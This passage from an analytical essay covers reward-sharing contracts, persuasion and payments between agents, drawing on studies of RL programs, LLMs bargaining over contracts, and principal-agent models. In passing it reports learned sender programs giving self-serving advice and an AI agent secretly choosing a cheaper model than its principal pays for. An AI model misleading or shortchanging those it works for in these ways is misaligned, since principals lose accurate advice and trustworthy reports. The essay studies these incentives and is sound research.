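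Sreenivas and Larson tested none of these explanations. Counting the rejections in the test episodes would show how much the first one matters. To test the last, they could train the receiver's moves on its reward before the sender's share is deducted, and deduct the share only when the receiver decides whether to accept. If the receiver then collected as much as it does with free advice, the missing reward would be the likely cause.

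### Capping the share

Sreenivas and Larson call for contract designs that produce more balanced outcomes. One simple option, which they did not test, is a cap on the share. The free-advice results at low visibility can be used to estimate the effect of a cap at 45°.

With honest advice, the receiver earns 53.72 before the transfer and the sender about 34.6. With self-serving advice, the receiver earns 33.24 and the sender 49.54. Since ĉ is about 0.73, the sender's best advice changes between shares of 0.6 and 0.8:

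| Share | Sender's best advice | Receiver keeps | Sender gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-serving | 33.2 | 49.5 | 82.8 |
| 0.2 | Self-serving | 26.6 | 56.2 | 82.8 |
| 0.4 | Self-serving | 19.9 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 0.6 | Self-serving | 13.3 | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| 0.8 | Honest | 10.7 | 77.5 | 88.3 |

Without a cap, the sender asks for a 0.8 share of the receiver's reward and gives honest advice. With a cap of 0.4, the sender has no reason to be honest, and their combined reward falls by 5.5. The receiver still gains from the cap, because it keeps 19.9 instead of 10.7 even though it earns 20 less before the transfer. The sender loses almost 15.

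At 60° the same cap would hurt the receiver. Self-serving advice is worth only 11.00 to it there, so at a share of 0.4 it would keep 6.6. It would do better to pay 0.8 for honest advice and keep 10.7. In general, a cap k that is too low for honest advice helps the receiver only if

(1 − k)V_RS > (1 − c)V_RR,

where c is the share it would otherwise pay for honest advice. If c is 0.8, the condition holds at 45° for any cap below about 0.68, but at 60° only for a cap of about 0.02 or less. The more the two sides disagree, the more the receiver loses when the advice stops being honest.

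A cap slightly above ĉ avoids this problem. With a cap of 0.75, the sender would still give honest advice at both angles, and the receiver would keep 13.4. But whoever sets the cap would have to know ĉ quite accurately, because a cap slightly too low would make the advice self-serving again. These figures assume that both programs respond ideally. The real receiver at 45° kept 5.52 under contracts, about half of the 10.7 in the table.

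Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, find a similar jump when a principal pays an AI agent a share of the value of its work. The agent secretly chooses between a cheap language model and a better, more expensive one, and decides how much text the model may generate. If the better model is worth using only at a larger share than the cheap one requires, the agent uses the cheap model up to a threshold share and then switches, provided the threshold is below 1. Capping the share below that threshold would leave the principal with the weaker model. She may prefer this, because her best contract is sometimes a low share for cheaper work, much as the receiver at 45° does better with worse advice at a lower price.

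Some American cities have capped what delivery platforms such as DoorDash charge restaurants. The usual commission was as high as 30 per cent of an order. In April 2020 San Francisco limited it to 15 per cent for independent restaurants, but not for chains. Li and Wang (2024), in *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, compared restaurants in 14 cities and states that introduced caps in 2020 with similar restaurants in places that did so later. Takeaway orders at independent restaurants, estimated from short visits recorded by mobile phones, fell by 2.5 per cent, and their sales after commission fell by 3.9 per cent. Both figures rose by 4.5 per cent for chains.

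The platforms' recommendations may explain this. After a cap, one large platform's city pages listed fewer independent restaurants and more restaurants from nearby cities without caps. Independents still earned about 4 per cent more from platform orders after commission, because they kept a larger share of each sale. But their direct takeaway sales fell by about 3 per cent, which Li and Wang attribute to fewer customers noticing them.

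*Price Controls in a Multi Sided Market* finds a better outcome for restaurants than Li and Wang do. It estimates that caps reduced platform sales by 7 per cent, but that an increase in direct orders largely made up for the loss. The two studies disagree about direct orders, and therefore about whether the caps helped restaurants. Both find that customers paid more. Li and Wang found that delivery fees rose by about 40 cents per order, and the other study estimates that customers' fees rose by 7 to 20 per cent.

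These platforms could also promote other restaurants that paid the full commission. The grid has only one receiver, so a capped sender can respond only by changing its offer. A marketplace with many sellers could give a seller whose commission is capped worse advice and also send her customers elsewhere.

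## When do reward transfers raise the total?

Contracts lowered the combined reward in Sreenivas and Larson's grid. But *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that self-interested players who can sign contracts will reach the highest total reward their game allows. In that paper, all players see the whole situation, and contracts can do much more than share one party's reward.

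### A fine for defecting

The first example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the contract, a defector must transfer 1.5 units of reward to the other player.

| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −1.5 each |
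| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each (the fines cancel) |

Without the contract, a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, for a total of −4, although if both cooperated, the total would be −2. With the contract, a player gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so cooperation is the dominant choice. Any fine above 1 would make it dominant, because a player gains 1 by defecting.

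Neither player has to sign, but refusing leads to −2 and signing leads to −1, so both prefer to sign. After signing, a player can still defect but must pay the fine.

For reward transfers to raise the total, the players have to agree on the payment before they act. Christoffersen and colleagues compare contracts with "gifting", in which players may hand over some of their reward during the game. Earlier work had proved that gifting does not change a game's equilibria, because a selfish player has nothing to gain by paying once the other player has cooperated.

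### The theorem

The general version covers games with any number of players and many steps. Before the game starts, one player proposes a contract, and any player can veto it. The contract sets a transfer for every combination of situation and actions, and it may also require a transfer on signing.

By the theorem, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game has the highest possible total reward. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as a player's vow never to clean a polluted river even under a contract that would make cleaning profitable.

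The theorem requires that every player observes the full state of the game, only one player may propose contracts, and the set of possible contracts is rich. A set is rich if the proposer can choose any schedule of transfers, up to the largest reward a player could collect over the whole game. A smaller set is enough if players can always tell from the next state who departed from the plan.

The proof has four steps, which the prisoner's dilemma can illustrate:

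1. A player that vetoes the contract gets what it would have earned without one, here −2, so it won't sign for less. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest total minus what the others would earn without a contract. That is −2 − (−2), or 0.
2. The proposer can reach this limit. Its contract prescribes the behaviour with the highest total and fines any departure heavily enough to deter it. A signing payment then takes each other player's gain. In the example, the fine of 1.5 secures cooperation and the other player pays 1 to sign, which leaves the proposer with 0 and the other with −2.
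3. The other player is now indifferent between signing and refusing, so it might refuse. But then the proposer could ask for 0.99, and the other player would sign because −1.99 is better than −2. Asking for 0.999 would be better still for the proposer, and so on without end. Since the proposer would have no best offer, refusing at exactly 1 cannot be part of an equilibrium.
4. A contract with a lower total could not give the proposer as much without leaving somebody else worse off than after a veto. The proposer therefore picks one with the highest total.

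The proposer maximises the total because it keeps everything that the contract adds. In the example, the contract adds 2 to the total, and the proposer's reward rises by 2 while the other player's doesn't change. Sreenivas and Larson's sender has the same advantage because only the sender makes offers.

The third step needs an assumption that the paper leaves out. Under its rules, all players, including the proposer, vote on the contract at the same time, and a single veto blocks it. A player who expects another to veto cannot change the result, so everyone vetoing every contract is also an equilibrium. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that their own, similar contracts also have this kind of equilibrium. The theorem holds only if each player votes as though its vote were decisive.

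The theorem also depends on having a single proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the first player keeps the right to propose only as long as it cooperates and the second defects. To keep that right, the first player proposes a contract that enforces this outcome, which yields a total of −3 per round instead of −2. The theorem still holds if the same player proposes repeatedly.

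### Learning programs in 2023

Christoffersen and colleagues then tested contracts on programs trained with PPO, in five games with 2, 4 and 8 players. The prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players invest in a shared fund, have no complex environment to explore. The other three games last many steps. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so players who eat too many now will have fewer later. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Emergency Merge, cars can hold up an ambulance that loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1.

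For each game, the researchers designed one type of contract and let the proposing program choose only a single number. In Cleanup, a player received up to 0.2 reward for each piece of waste it removed, with the other players contributing equally. In Emergency Merge, the ambulance transferred reward to cars for staying behind it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation with 2, 4 and 8 players, while programs that trained selfishly or could only give gifts did far worse. In Cleanup with 4 and 8 players, ordinary training with contracts fell short. The paper suggests that the proposer chose among contracts before the programs had learned to respond to them, so its estimates of the contracts' value were unreliable.

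To fix this, the programs trained in two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, they played under random contracts. They then kept their behaviour in the game fixed and learned only what to propose and accept. With this method, contracts did at least as well as joint training in nearly every version of the three longer games. In joint training, one program controls all the players and maximises their total reward. Contracts sometimes did better, because the joint program has far more combinations of actions to explore as the number of players grows.

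One exception was Harvest with two players, where selfish training produced the highest total. The grid was large enough for both to eat without getting in each other's way, so a contract had little to correct. Another was the public goods game, where the two-stage method did worse than joint training, especially with more players, although ordinary training with contracts did not. The larger games are also a weak test of consent, because in the second stage of training only two of the other players, drawn at random, decided whether to accept a contract, even when there were seven.

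Sreenivas and Larson's sender also starts with random offers, but the sender and receiver keep learning together. If their lower totals came from poor estimates, letting the receiver first learn how to act under random contracts might help.

### Language models with contracts

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts with language models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests with another who may keep the proceeds, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

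Each player proposed a contract that assigned a number of points to every action. A player who took an action would receive that many points from the others or, if the number was negative, give them that many. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

The paper scales results so that 0 is what a player earns if everyone defects and 1 is what it earns if everyone cooperates. The average was 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.80 with contracts. Contracts also did better than a mediator to which players could delegate their choices (about 0.70), repeated play with the same partner (0.59) and the better of two reputation systems (0.32).

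| Model | No mechanism | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.45 |

Every model earned more with contracts, but the two Gemini versions got more than the cooperative share and the other four got less. Under the contracts, players who take the same action pay or receive the same amount, so the payments cancel when everyone cooperates. A model can therefore get more than the cooperative share (a score above 1) only when players act differently, such as when another player defects and has to pay.

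Claude's low average comes almost entirely from the public goods game. It scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in the other three games, but in the public goods game it earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. That figure is uncertain (±0.62, from three repetitions), and Tewolde and colleagues say only that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts. The six models averaged 1.44 points, close to the 1.5 available with full cooperation. A contract can therefore achieve nearly the maximum total and still leave one party worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

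The models were fairly good at designing contracts. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposals made cooperating at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did, compared with 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's proposals succeeded 83 per cent of the time and the other models' between 50 and 67 per cent. Outside the trust game, at least one proposal usually won every player's approval, and the players signed the winning contract even more often. One good proposal was often enough, so a weak designer could benefit from a better designer's proposal.

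Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earn more become more common. The average rose to almost exactly 1 with contracts and fell to 0.02 without them. Contracts were less useful in the stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best choice for a player who expects the other to cooperate. The average there was 4.33 out of 5 with contracts, 3.67 without any mechanism and 4.79 with repeated play. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged only 3.53 with contracts, which Tewolde and colleagues take as a sign that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

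### When each side makes its own promises

All of these contracts need everyone's consent. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal publication 2005), Jackson and Wilkie let each player make binding promises of payment without the others' consent. They find that this often fails to produce the highest total, even though all players are fully informed and contracts cost nothing to write.

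In their main example, two players can each contribute to a public good. Contributing lowers a player's own reward by 5. The first contribution adds 4 to each player's reward, and the second adds another 3. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0.

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Both are then willing to contribute. But if the second player makes this promise, the first can do better by instead offering slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including her own. Contributing would now cost her that extra payment, so she doesn't contribute, while the second player still does. The first player gets almost 3 instead of 2, the second gets just above 0, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

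Jackson and Wilkie explain when this happens using what they call the solo payoff, the most a player could secure if only that player could make promises. With two players, each can cancel the other's promises by promising the same amounts back, and can then add the promises it likes best. A stable outcome must therefore give each player at least its solo payoff. In this example each player's solo payoff is 3, so a stable outcome would need a total of at least 6, but the players can never have more than 4 between them.

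In a prisoner's dilemma like these, a player's solo payoff equals the total payoff when only the other player cooperates, minus the other player's payoff when neither cooperates. The last row of the table applies this formula to the game with the fine of 1.5.

| Game | Each player, neither cooperates | Total, one cooperates | Solo payoff, each | Total, both cooperate | Can promises support cooperation? |
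|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public good | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Jackson and Wilkie's second version | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Christoffersen and colleagues' game | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | Yes |

The table shows that whether unilateral promises can achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues summarise the result as saying that such promises will not achieve it. But their own prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the table's last row, with 3 added to each, so promises could support cooperation there too.

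With three or more players, promises can support any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than an equilibrium of the original game. A player can commit to its part in the outcome by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it deviates. If there were only one other player, that player could cancel the commitment by returning the money, but with two others, either one would have to pay twice what it received to cancel it alone. Two players can get the same benefit if a third party holds deposits from them.

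*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players who make their promises in turn can support more efficient outcomes of a certain type than players who promise simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie expect taking turns to change little.

Promises of payment produce the highest total reward when only one side's action affects the other, as when a steel mill pollutes a nearby laundry. The laundry can pay the mill to pollute less, and the mill has no reason to interfere with the laundry's actions.

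### What a single share leaves out

A sender and receiver partly resemble the mill and the laundry, because only the receiver acts on the grid. They meet one of the three conditions of Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, since only the sender proposes contracts, but they fail the other two.

A receiver that sees only the nearby cells can't tell which state it is in, so a contract that prescribes the best action in every state is of little use to it. The receiver needs the sender's advice, but a low reward doesn't show whether that advice was dishonest or the apples were far away. Fining the sender for bad advice would require someone who could check the advice afterwards.

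The contracts are also very limited. They include no signing payment, so the share alone has to give the sender a reason to be honest and leave the receiver enough reward to accept. For the receiver with better search and good visibility, probably no share does both at 45° or 60°.

A signing payment could solve this problem. At a share of 0.8, honest advice would leave that receiver with 9.79 per episode, compared with 22.33 on its own. If the sender paid it 12.54 on signing, the receiver would be no worse off than alone. The sender would collect 39.15 and keep 26.61 after the payment, in addition to its own reward from the objects. That 26.61 is the receiver's entire gain from the advice, as the theorem predicts for a proposer.

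Even with a signing payment, Sreenivas and Larson's sender would not have the theorem's guarantee, because the sender can recommend only two policies or a mixture of them, and the policy with the highest total may not be one of the two. The theorem also applies to players who have already found their best strategies, while the programs in the grid lost reward even at 0°, where they had no conflict.

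### Limits on what the proposer can take

Letting several players propose could divide the gain more fairly, but it can lower the total, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts set the same terms for everyone, so players are treated equally if they all cooperate. But their theorem shows only that cooperation is one possible equilibrium, and everybody defecting is another.

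Christoffersen and colleagues instead suggest limiting the size of transfers, and warn that this may reduce the total. They don't work out an example, but their prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. If no transfer can exceed 0.9, at least one player always gains by defecting, even after the fine, so no contract can sustain mutual cooperation. The highest achievable total then falls from −2 to −3. If the limit is 1.5, the players can cooperate, but the proposer can still demand 1 on signing and take the whole gain.

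Banning signing payments isn't enough, since the contract could still make the other player pay whenever both cooperate. Combining the ban with a limit of 1.2 works better. The other player would then pay at most 0.2 when both cooperate, because if it had to pay more, it would rather defect and pay the fine of 1.2. The proposer ends up with −0.8 and the other player with −1.2, and the total is still −2.

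In this game, a limit of 1.2 protects the other player and makes the division fairer without reducing the total. But whoever sets the limit has to know the payoffs well, because a limit of 0.9 ends the cooperation that produced the gain.

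## What changes if the sender pays the receiver?

If the sender pays the receiver a fraction k of its own reward S, the receiver has a reason to care about the sender's reward, whereas when the receiver pays, the sender has a reason to care about the receiver's. The sender keeps (1 − k)S, and the receiver gets kS on top of its own reward R. Their total reward is still R + S.

If the sender pays the receiver a share k of its reward, the receiver's preferences change and the sender's stay the same, as long as k is below 1. In the grid, a sender at 60° gets 0.5 from an apple and about 0.87 from a diamond. If it gives up half of its reward, the receiver gets 1.25 for an apple and 0.43 for a diamond, so the receiver's reward vector turns 19° towards the sender's. At k = 0.8 it turns 26°, which leaves 34° between the two vectors, the same angle as when the receiver pays a share of 0.8.

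At 180°, the sender loses 1 for every apple, so paying the receiver a fraction k of the sender's reward would reduce the receiver's own reward per apple from 1 to 1 − k.

Sreenivas and Larson tested payments only from the receiver to the sender, but their free-advice results give a rough idea of when payments from the sender could help. At low visibility the sender has little reason to pay, because the receiver already follows self-serving advice without payment. At high visibility and 90°, the simple receiver earns 11.69 alone. Judging by the low-visibility results, following purely self-serving advice would earn the receiver about −6 and the sender about 48. The receiver would therefore need about 38 per cent of the sender's reward to be no worse off than alone. The sender would keep about 30, compared with −3.4 when its advice was free and 6.5 when it could charge. This estimate is optimistic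 for the sender, because a receiver that sees most of the grid could accept the payment and still go after the apples in view.

### The letter game in reverse

Suppose the professor writes no letters and instead gives the recruiter a fraction k of his reward. Each hire then brings her k on top of her own gain or loss, so a strong student is worth 1 + k to her and a weak one −1 + k. One student in three is strong, so hiring everybody earns her an average of

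(1 + k)/3 + 2(−1 + k)/3 = k − 1/3

per student. At k = 1/3 she is willing to hire every student. The professor then gets 1 per student and gives away a third of it, which leaves him 2/3, and she gets 0. Both payoffs are exactly what they were with persuasion alone.

He can also combine the two methods. If he offers k = 0.2 and recommends all the strong students and three quarters of the weak ones, she gains 100 × 1.2 from the strong and loses 150 × 0.8 from the weak, for a net gain of 0. He keeps 0.8 from each of the 250 hires, a total of 200, which is again 2/3 per student.

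| Letters | k | Students hired, of 300 | Professor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the strong, half the weak | 0 | 200 | 2/3 | 0 |
| All the strong, three quarters of the weak | 0.2 | 250 | 2/3 | 0 |
| None | 1/3 | 300 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Strong students only | 0 | 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Strong students only | 1 | 300 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last row shows why the professor must pay more when the recruiter is better informed. A recruiter who knows that a student is weak will hire him only if k is 1, which leaves the professor nothing. A recruiter who can't tell the students apart needs a k of only 1/3, because her gains from the strong students cover part of her losses from the weak ones.

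Paying and persuading are equally good for the professor only because the recruiter loses exactly what he gains from a weak student. With a different loss, one method is better:

| Recruiter's loss per weak hire | Professor, persuasion alone | k at which she hires everyone | Professor after paying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

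The recruiter gets 0 in every case, so the professor receives the whole total and prefers whichever method makes it larger. When the recruiter's loss from hiring a weak student is below 1, each weak student she hires adds to the total, so it is worth paying her to hire them all. When her loss is above 1, hiring weak students reduces the total, and a share of the recruiter's reward could make the professor honest. Who should pay whom therefore depends on whose preferred policy produces the larger total.

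### Informing first, paying later

The professor pays a fixed fraction of his reward, so he can't adjust the fraction for particular actions or advice. In Luo's model, the sender can choose a different payment for each action and each piece of advice, and the two sides interact over many periods. Only the sender sees the current situation, which may depend on the previous one. At the start, the sender commits to a plan for what it will disclose and pay in each period, depending on everything the receiver has done up to then. The sender observes the receiver's actions, and payments can go only from sender to receiver.

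A sender that wants the receiver to work harder or accept a worse ride can reward it with money or with better information later. Luo's main theorem is that there is always an optimal contract in which the sender pays money only after it has committed to reveal the full situation in every later period. The theorem holds for any rewards, any rule for how the situation changes and any discount rate that both sides share. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions.

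In the letter game, suppose the recruiter loses 2 on each weak student she hires, so the professor recommends a quarter of the weak students and her average payoff is 0. He now wants to give her 1/3 per student as a reward for something she did earlier. He could pay her that amount, or he could write honest letters, which would also give her 1/3 per student. With honest letters, he would lose only the 50 weak students she would otherwise have hired, or 1/6 per student.

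If she loses only 0.8 on a weak student, the professor loses more by rewarding her with honest letters alone than by paying her. With persuasion alone she hires 125 weak students, so giving her 1/3 through honesty would lose him 125/300, or about 0.42 per student. He can instead tell her the truth about every student and pay her 0.8 for each of the same 125 weak ones. She makes the same hires as before, and the payments come to 100/300. This again gives her 1/3 at a cost of 1/3, as simply paying her would.

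Rewarding the receiver with information alone can backfire, because an informed receiver may switch to an action that helps it slightly and hurts the sender badly. A sender that can also pay can prevent this by compensating the receiver for keeping its old action. Combining information with payments never costs the sender more than payments alone, and sometimes costs less. The sender can therefore keep replacing payments with promises of future honesty until it has promised complete honesty.

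The theorem guarantees only that one optimal contract has this form. Others may pay earlier, especially where rewarding the receiver with information reduces the sender's payoff as much as giving an equal reward in money, as in the original letter game. For situations that are independent from one period to the next, Luo also works out when every optimal contract must make some use of promised information. For this to hold, rewarding the receiver with information must at the outset reduce the sender's payoff less than giving an equal reward in money, and every optimal contract must sometimes require an action the receiver would not choose on its own, given its beliefs at that moment.

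Even when the sender can pay the receiver, being honest from the start can earn the sender less than persuasion. In a single round, a professor who wrote honest letters and paid the recruiter 1 for each weak student would be left with 1/3, half of what he gets by persuasion. He does better by withholding information because he can't charge for it. Luo notes that a sender able to charge could sell full information for what it is worth to the receiver, then pay the receiver to do whatever maximises their total payoff. Over many rounds, the sender can also use the information it has withheld so far as a future reward.

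Luo's main example is Uber, which knows more about a ride than the driver does when it offers her the ride. She wants only the good rides, while Uber wants her to take them all. At first, Uber mixes good and bad rides as it would in a one-off game of persuasion, and counts the rides she accepts against her own interest. Once she has accepted enough of these, Uber promotes her. From then on, it tells her which rides are good and pays her to take the bad ones, which she can refuse without penalty. If there are several kinds of ride, Uber makes this change for one kind at a time, which creates a series of tiers. The result requires that, for at least one kind of ride, Uber gains more from a bad ride than it costs to compensate the driver.

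Uber's loyalty programme has four tiers, from Blue to Diamond, which show drivers different amounts of trip information. Luo offers the model as a possible explanation. But the comparison relies on public descriptions of the programme, and a company might have other reasons to reveal more to experienced drivers, such as keeping them from leaving.

The scheme also needs a receiver who thinks ahead. Earlier work had shown that if the receiver cares only about the present, a sender can do no better over time than in a single round of persuasion. Luo proves that if the receiver is very patient and the situation starts from its long-run distribution, the sender can expect at least the single-round result. The receiver in the grid treats each episode as a separate decision, so a promise of honest advice ten episodes later would probably have no effect on it.

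### Selling to a buyer with a limited budget

In *Selling Information While Being an Interested Party*, Castiglioni, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2023) allow payments in both directions. Their seller has information and cares what the buyer does with it. Buyers come in several types, which differ in what they want and how much they can spend. The seller knows how common each type is but not which type the buyer is.

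The seller first offers a menu. Each item combines a signalling policy, a price and a schedule of repayments. The buyer picks an item and pays for it before learning anything. The seller then observes the situation and sends a signal, and the buyer acts. Finally, the seller pays the buyer an amount that depends on the signal and the action. The seller is bound by these terms, but the buyer can walk away at any point.

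This procedure extends one by Chen and colleagues (2020), which has no final repayment because its seller cares only about revenue. Here the repayment gives the seller some control over what the buyer does. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the seller can get its best possible result by asking for the buyer's entire budget in advance and paying money back only if the buyer follows its recommendation. The price works partly as a deposit. If the recruiter in the original letter game has deposited 1 and gets it back only by obeying, she is willing to hire a student she knows to be weak, because she loses 1 whether she hires the student or forfeits the deposit. But she would hand over the deposit only if she expected to at least break even on average, which still limits how many weak students the professor can recommend.

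The recruiter's budget matters most when honest advice is valuable. Suppose again that she loses 2 on a weak student. Without any payment, the professor earns 0.5 per student. If she can spend 1/3 per student, he can sell her honest letters at that price and earn 2/3. If she can afford only 0.1, he does best to charge her 0.1 and recommend 17.5 per cent of the weak students, which earns him 0.55. The smaller budget gets her worse advice, but only the professor is worse off, because she ends up with 0 in either case.

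The paper is mainly about whether a seller could compute its best offer. A seller that offers a menu can do this in polynomial time, meaning the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This holds for any number of types, actions and situations.

Without a menu, the seller must choose a single signalling policy for all buyers, and the problem becomes APX-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can then get arbitrarily close to the best result in every case. Menus help because buyers reveal something about their type by what they choose, as phone customers do when they pick a tariff. Castiglioni and colleagues find some exceptions:

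- If the number of buyer types is fixed, the seller can compute the best single policy in polynomial time.
- If the number of actions is fixed and the seller can't charge in advance, it can get as close to the best result as it likes in polynomial time. If it can charge, the problem is hard again.
- If only the number of situations is fixed, the problem is hard whether or not the seller can charge.

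For the hard cases, an approximate method guarantees a chosen fraction of the best result, minus a loss that shrinks exponentially as the fraction gets smaller. Ignoring constants, a seller could guarantee itself a tenth of the best result minus about 0.001, if its reward from the buyer's action ranges from 0 to 1. The method runs in polynomial time if the number of actions or situations is fixed, and somewhat more slowly otherwise. A guarantee of a tenth is weak, but the method may do much better on a typical problem.

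A marketplace with thousands of different sellers might therefore find it easier to design a good choice of advice plans than one good plan for everyone. However, the seller in this model knows what each type wants, what each type can afford and how likely each situation is. The model also assumes that the seller always makes the promised repayments, which is a strong assumption when the buyer has already handed over her whole budget.

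### A principal that learns what to pay

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies payment without persuasion, where the principal has no information to share. The principal watches an agent move through a sequence of states and, in each state, offers a contract that promises a payment for each possible outcome. It sees the outcome but not the agent's action, and it can't make the agent pay.

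In a two-step example, the agent can make an effort at each step, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds nine times in ten, or do nothing, which succeeds one time in ten. The principal gets about 1.56 from a success and nothing from a failure. If it pays 1 for a success, the agent expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 from making an effort and 0.1 from doing nothing. The paper assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so the agent makes the effort. The principal keeps an average of 0.5 per step. Over both steps, it keeps 1 and the agent gets 0.2.

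The principal could do slightly better by threatening to pay nothing at the second step if the agent fails at the first. The agent would then have more to lose by failing, so it would make an effort at the first step for a payment of 0.9 instead of 1. The principal's total would rise to 1.04, but the agent's would fall to 0.1, reducing their combined total. After a failure, though, the principal would want to abandon the threat, because a new contract would earn it another 0.5. Ivanov and colleagues rule out such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as Christoffersen and colleagues do. A principal that could not commit in advance could not run Luo's loyalty programme, because once a driver had taken the bad rides, the principal would do better to keep withholding information.

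The algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Start with any set of contracts, such as paying nothing in every state.
2. Find the agent's best response to every contract it could be offered in each state, assuming that later contracts stay as they are.
3. Find the principal's best contracts against an agent that behaves in this way.
4. Go back to the second step, and stop when the contracts no longer change.

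For a game of T steps, Ivanov and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The first round corrects the contracts for the last step, because no later steps affect them. Once those are correct, the next round corrects the contracts for the step before, and so on back to the start. If the game has no fixed end, there is no last step to begin from, and the procedure may never converge.

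The proof assumes that both sides solve their own problems exactly. When they have to learn, Ivanov and colleagues use Q-learning for both, and small errors can matter a great deal. In the two-step example, a principal that pays 1.01 for a success at the last step instead of 1 loses about 0.01. If it pays 0.99, the agent stops making an effort and the principal's average falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. Ivanov and colleagues suggest "nudging", or paying a little more than seems necessary, and prove a limit on how much the principal can then lose through learning errors.

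They first tested the method on randomly generated games with two choices at each point. Without any nudging, the principal came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best possible result against an agent that responded perfectly. It chose the right action to encourage in only about 90 per cent of states, but the mistakes were probably in states that the agent seldom reached or that mattered little.

The larger test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. A player gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so their total reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. Players that learn selfishly take coins of both colours. The principal here is an outsider that aims first to maximise the players' total reward and second to keep its payments low. It looks for payments that make cooperation each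 player's best choice whatever the other does.

In training, the players earned the same total reward as fully cooperative players, and the principal paid them just over 30 per cent of that total. The researchers then fixed the principal's policy and trained new players from scratch. The total and the payments changed little, and the new players followed the principal's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to work well.

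Ivanov and colleagues also tested a fixed percentage, which is the most relevant comparison for a reward-sharing contract. Each player received a constant fraction of the other's earnings, with the same overall budget. The total reward was much lower because the fixed fraction paid too much in some states and too little in others. The professor's k has the same weakness, since he pays the recruiter for hiring strong students she would have hired without payment if she had known who they were.

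The learned payments had advantages that a sender in the grid would lack. During training, the principal could look up the players' estimates of what each action was worth, which a marketplace could not do with its sellers. It also paid from outside the game, so the payments did not reduce the total it was trying to raise. Everybody could see the whole board, so the experiment doesn't show whether a program could learn to combine payments with advice.

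## Can one side profit from the way the other learns?

A learner chooses based on what its past choices have earned, so the other side can influence what it does today through what it paid before, whereas a party that always responds optimally considers only the current offer. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) work out how a principal should pay an agent who learns this way. The principal's best plan is often to offer the agent a generous share of the proceeds for a while and then nothing.

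### Working for nothing

In their main example, scaled here so that a success is worth $60 to the principal, the agent has three choices. His average payoffs per round are:

| Agent's choice | Cost to him | Chance of success | Payoff at a share of 2/3 | Payoff at a share of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate effort | $10 | 1/2 | $10 | −$10 |
| Hard work | $30 | 1 | $10 | −$30 |

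If the principal offers the same share in every round, she has to offer 1/3 to get moderate effort and 2/3 to get hard work. She keeps an average of $20 per round either way.

Now suppose they work together for 100 rounds, and the agent always makes the choice that would have earned him the most so far. For the first 50 rounds she offers slightly more than 2/3, and he works hard. By then, hard work and moderate effort would each have earned him about $500. She then stops paying. Every further round takes $30 off the total for hard work and $10 off the total for moderate effort, so he soon switches to moderate effort and keeps it up until its total reaches zero at round 100. In the second half she averages $30 per round without paying him, which brings her overall average to $25. He loses the $500 he gained in the first half.

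The agent behaves as though his share were the average of all the shares offered so far. That average is 2/3 at round 50 and doesn't fall to 1/3, where moderate effort stops being worthwhile, until round 100. An agent who considered only the current offer would have stopped working at round 51.

### Regret and swap regret

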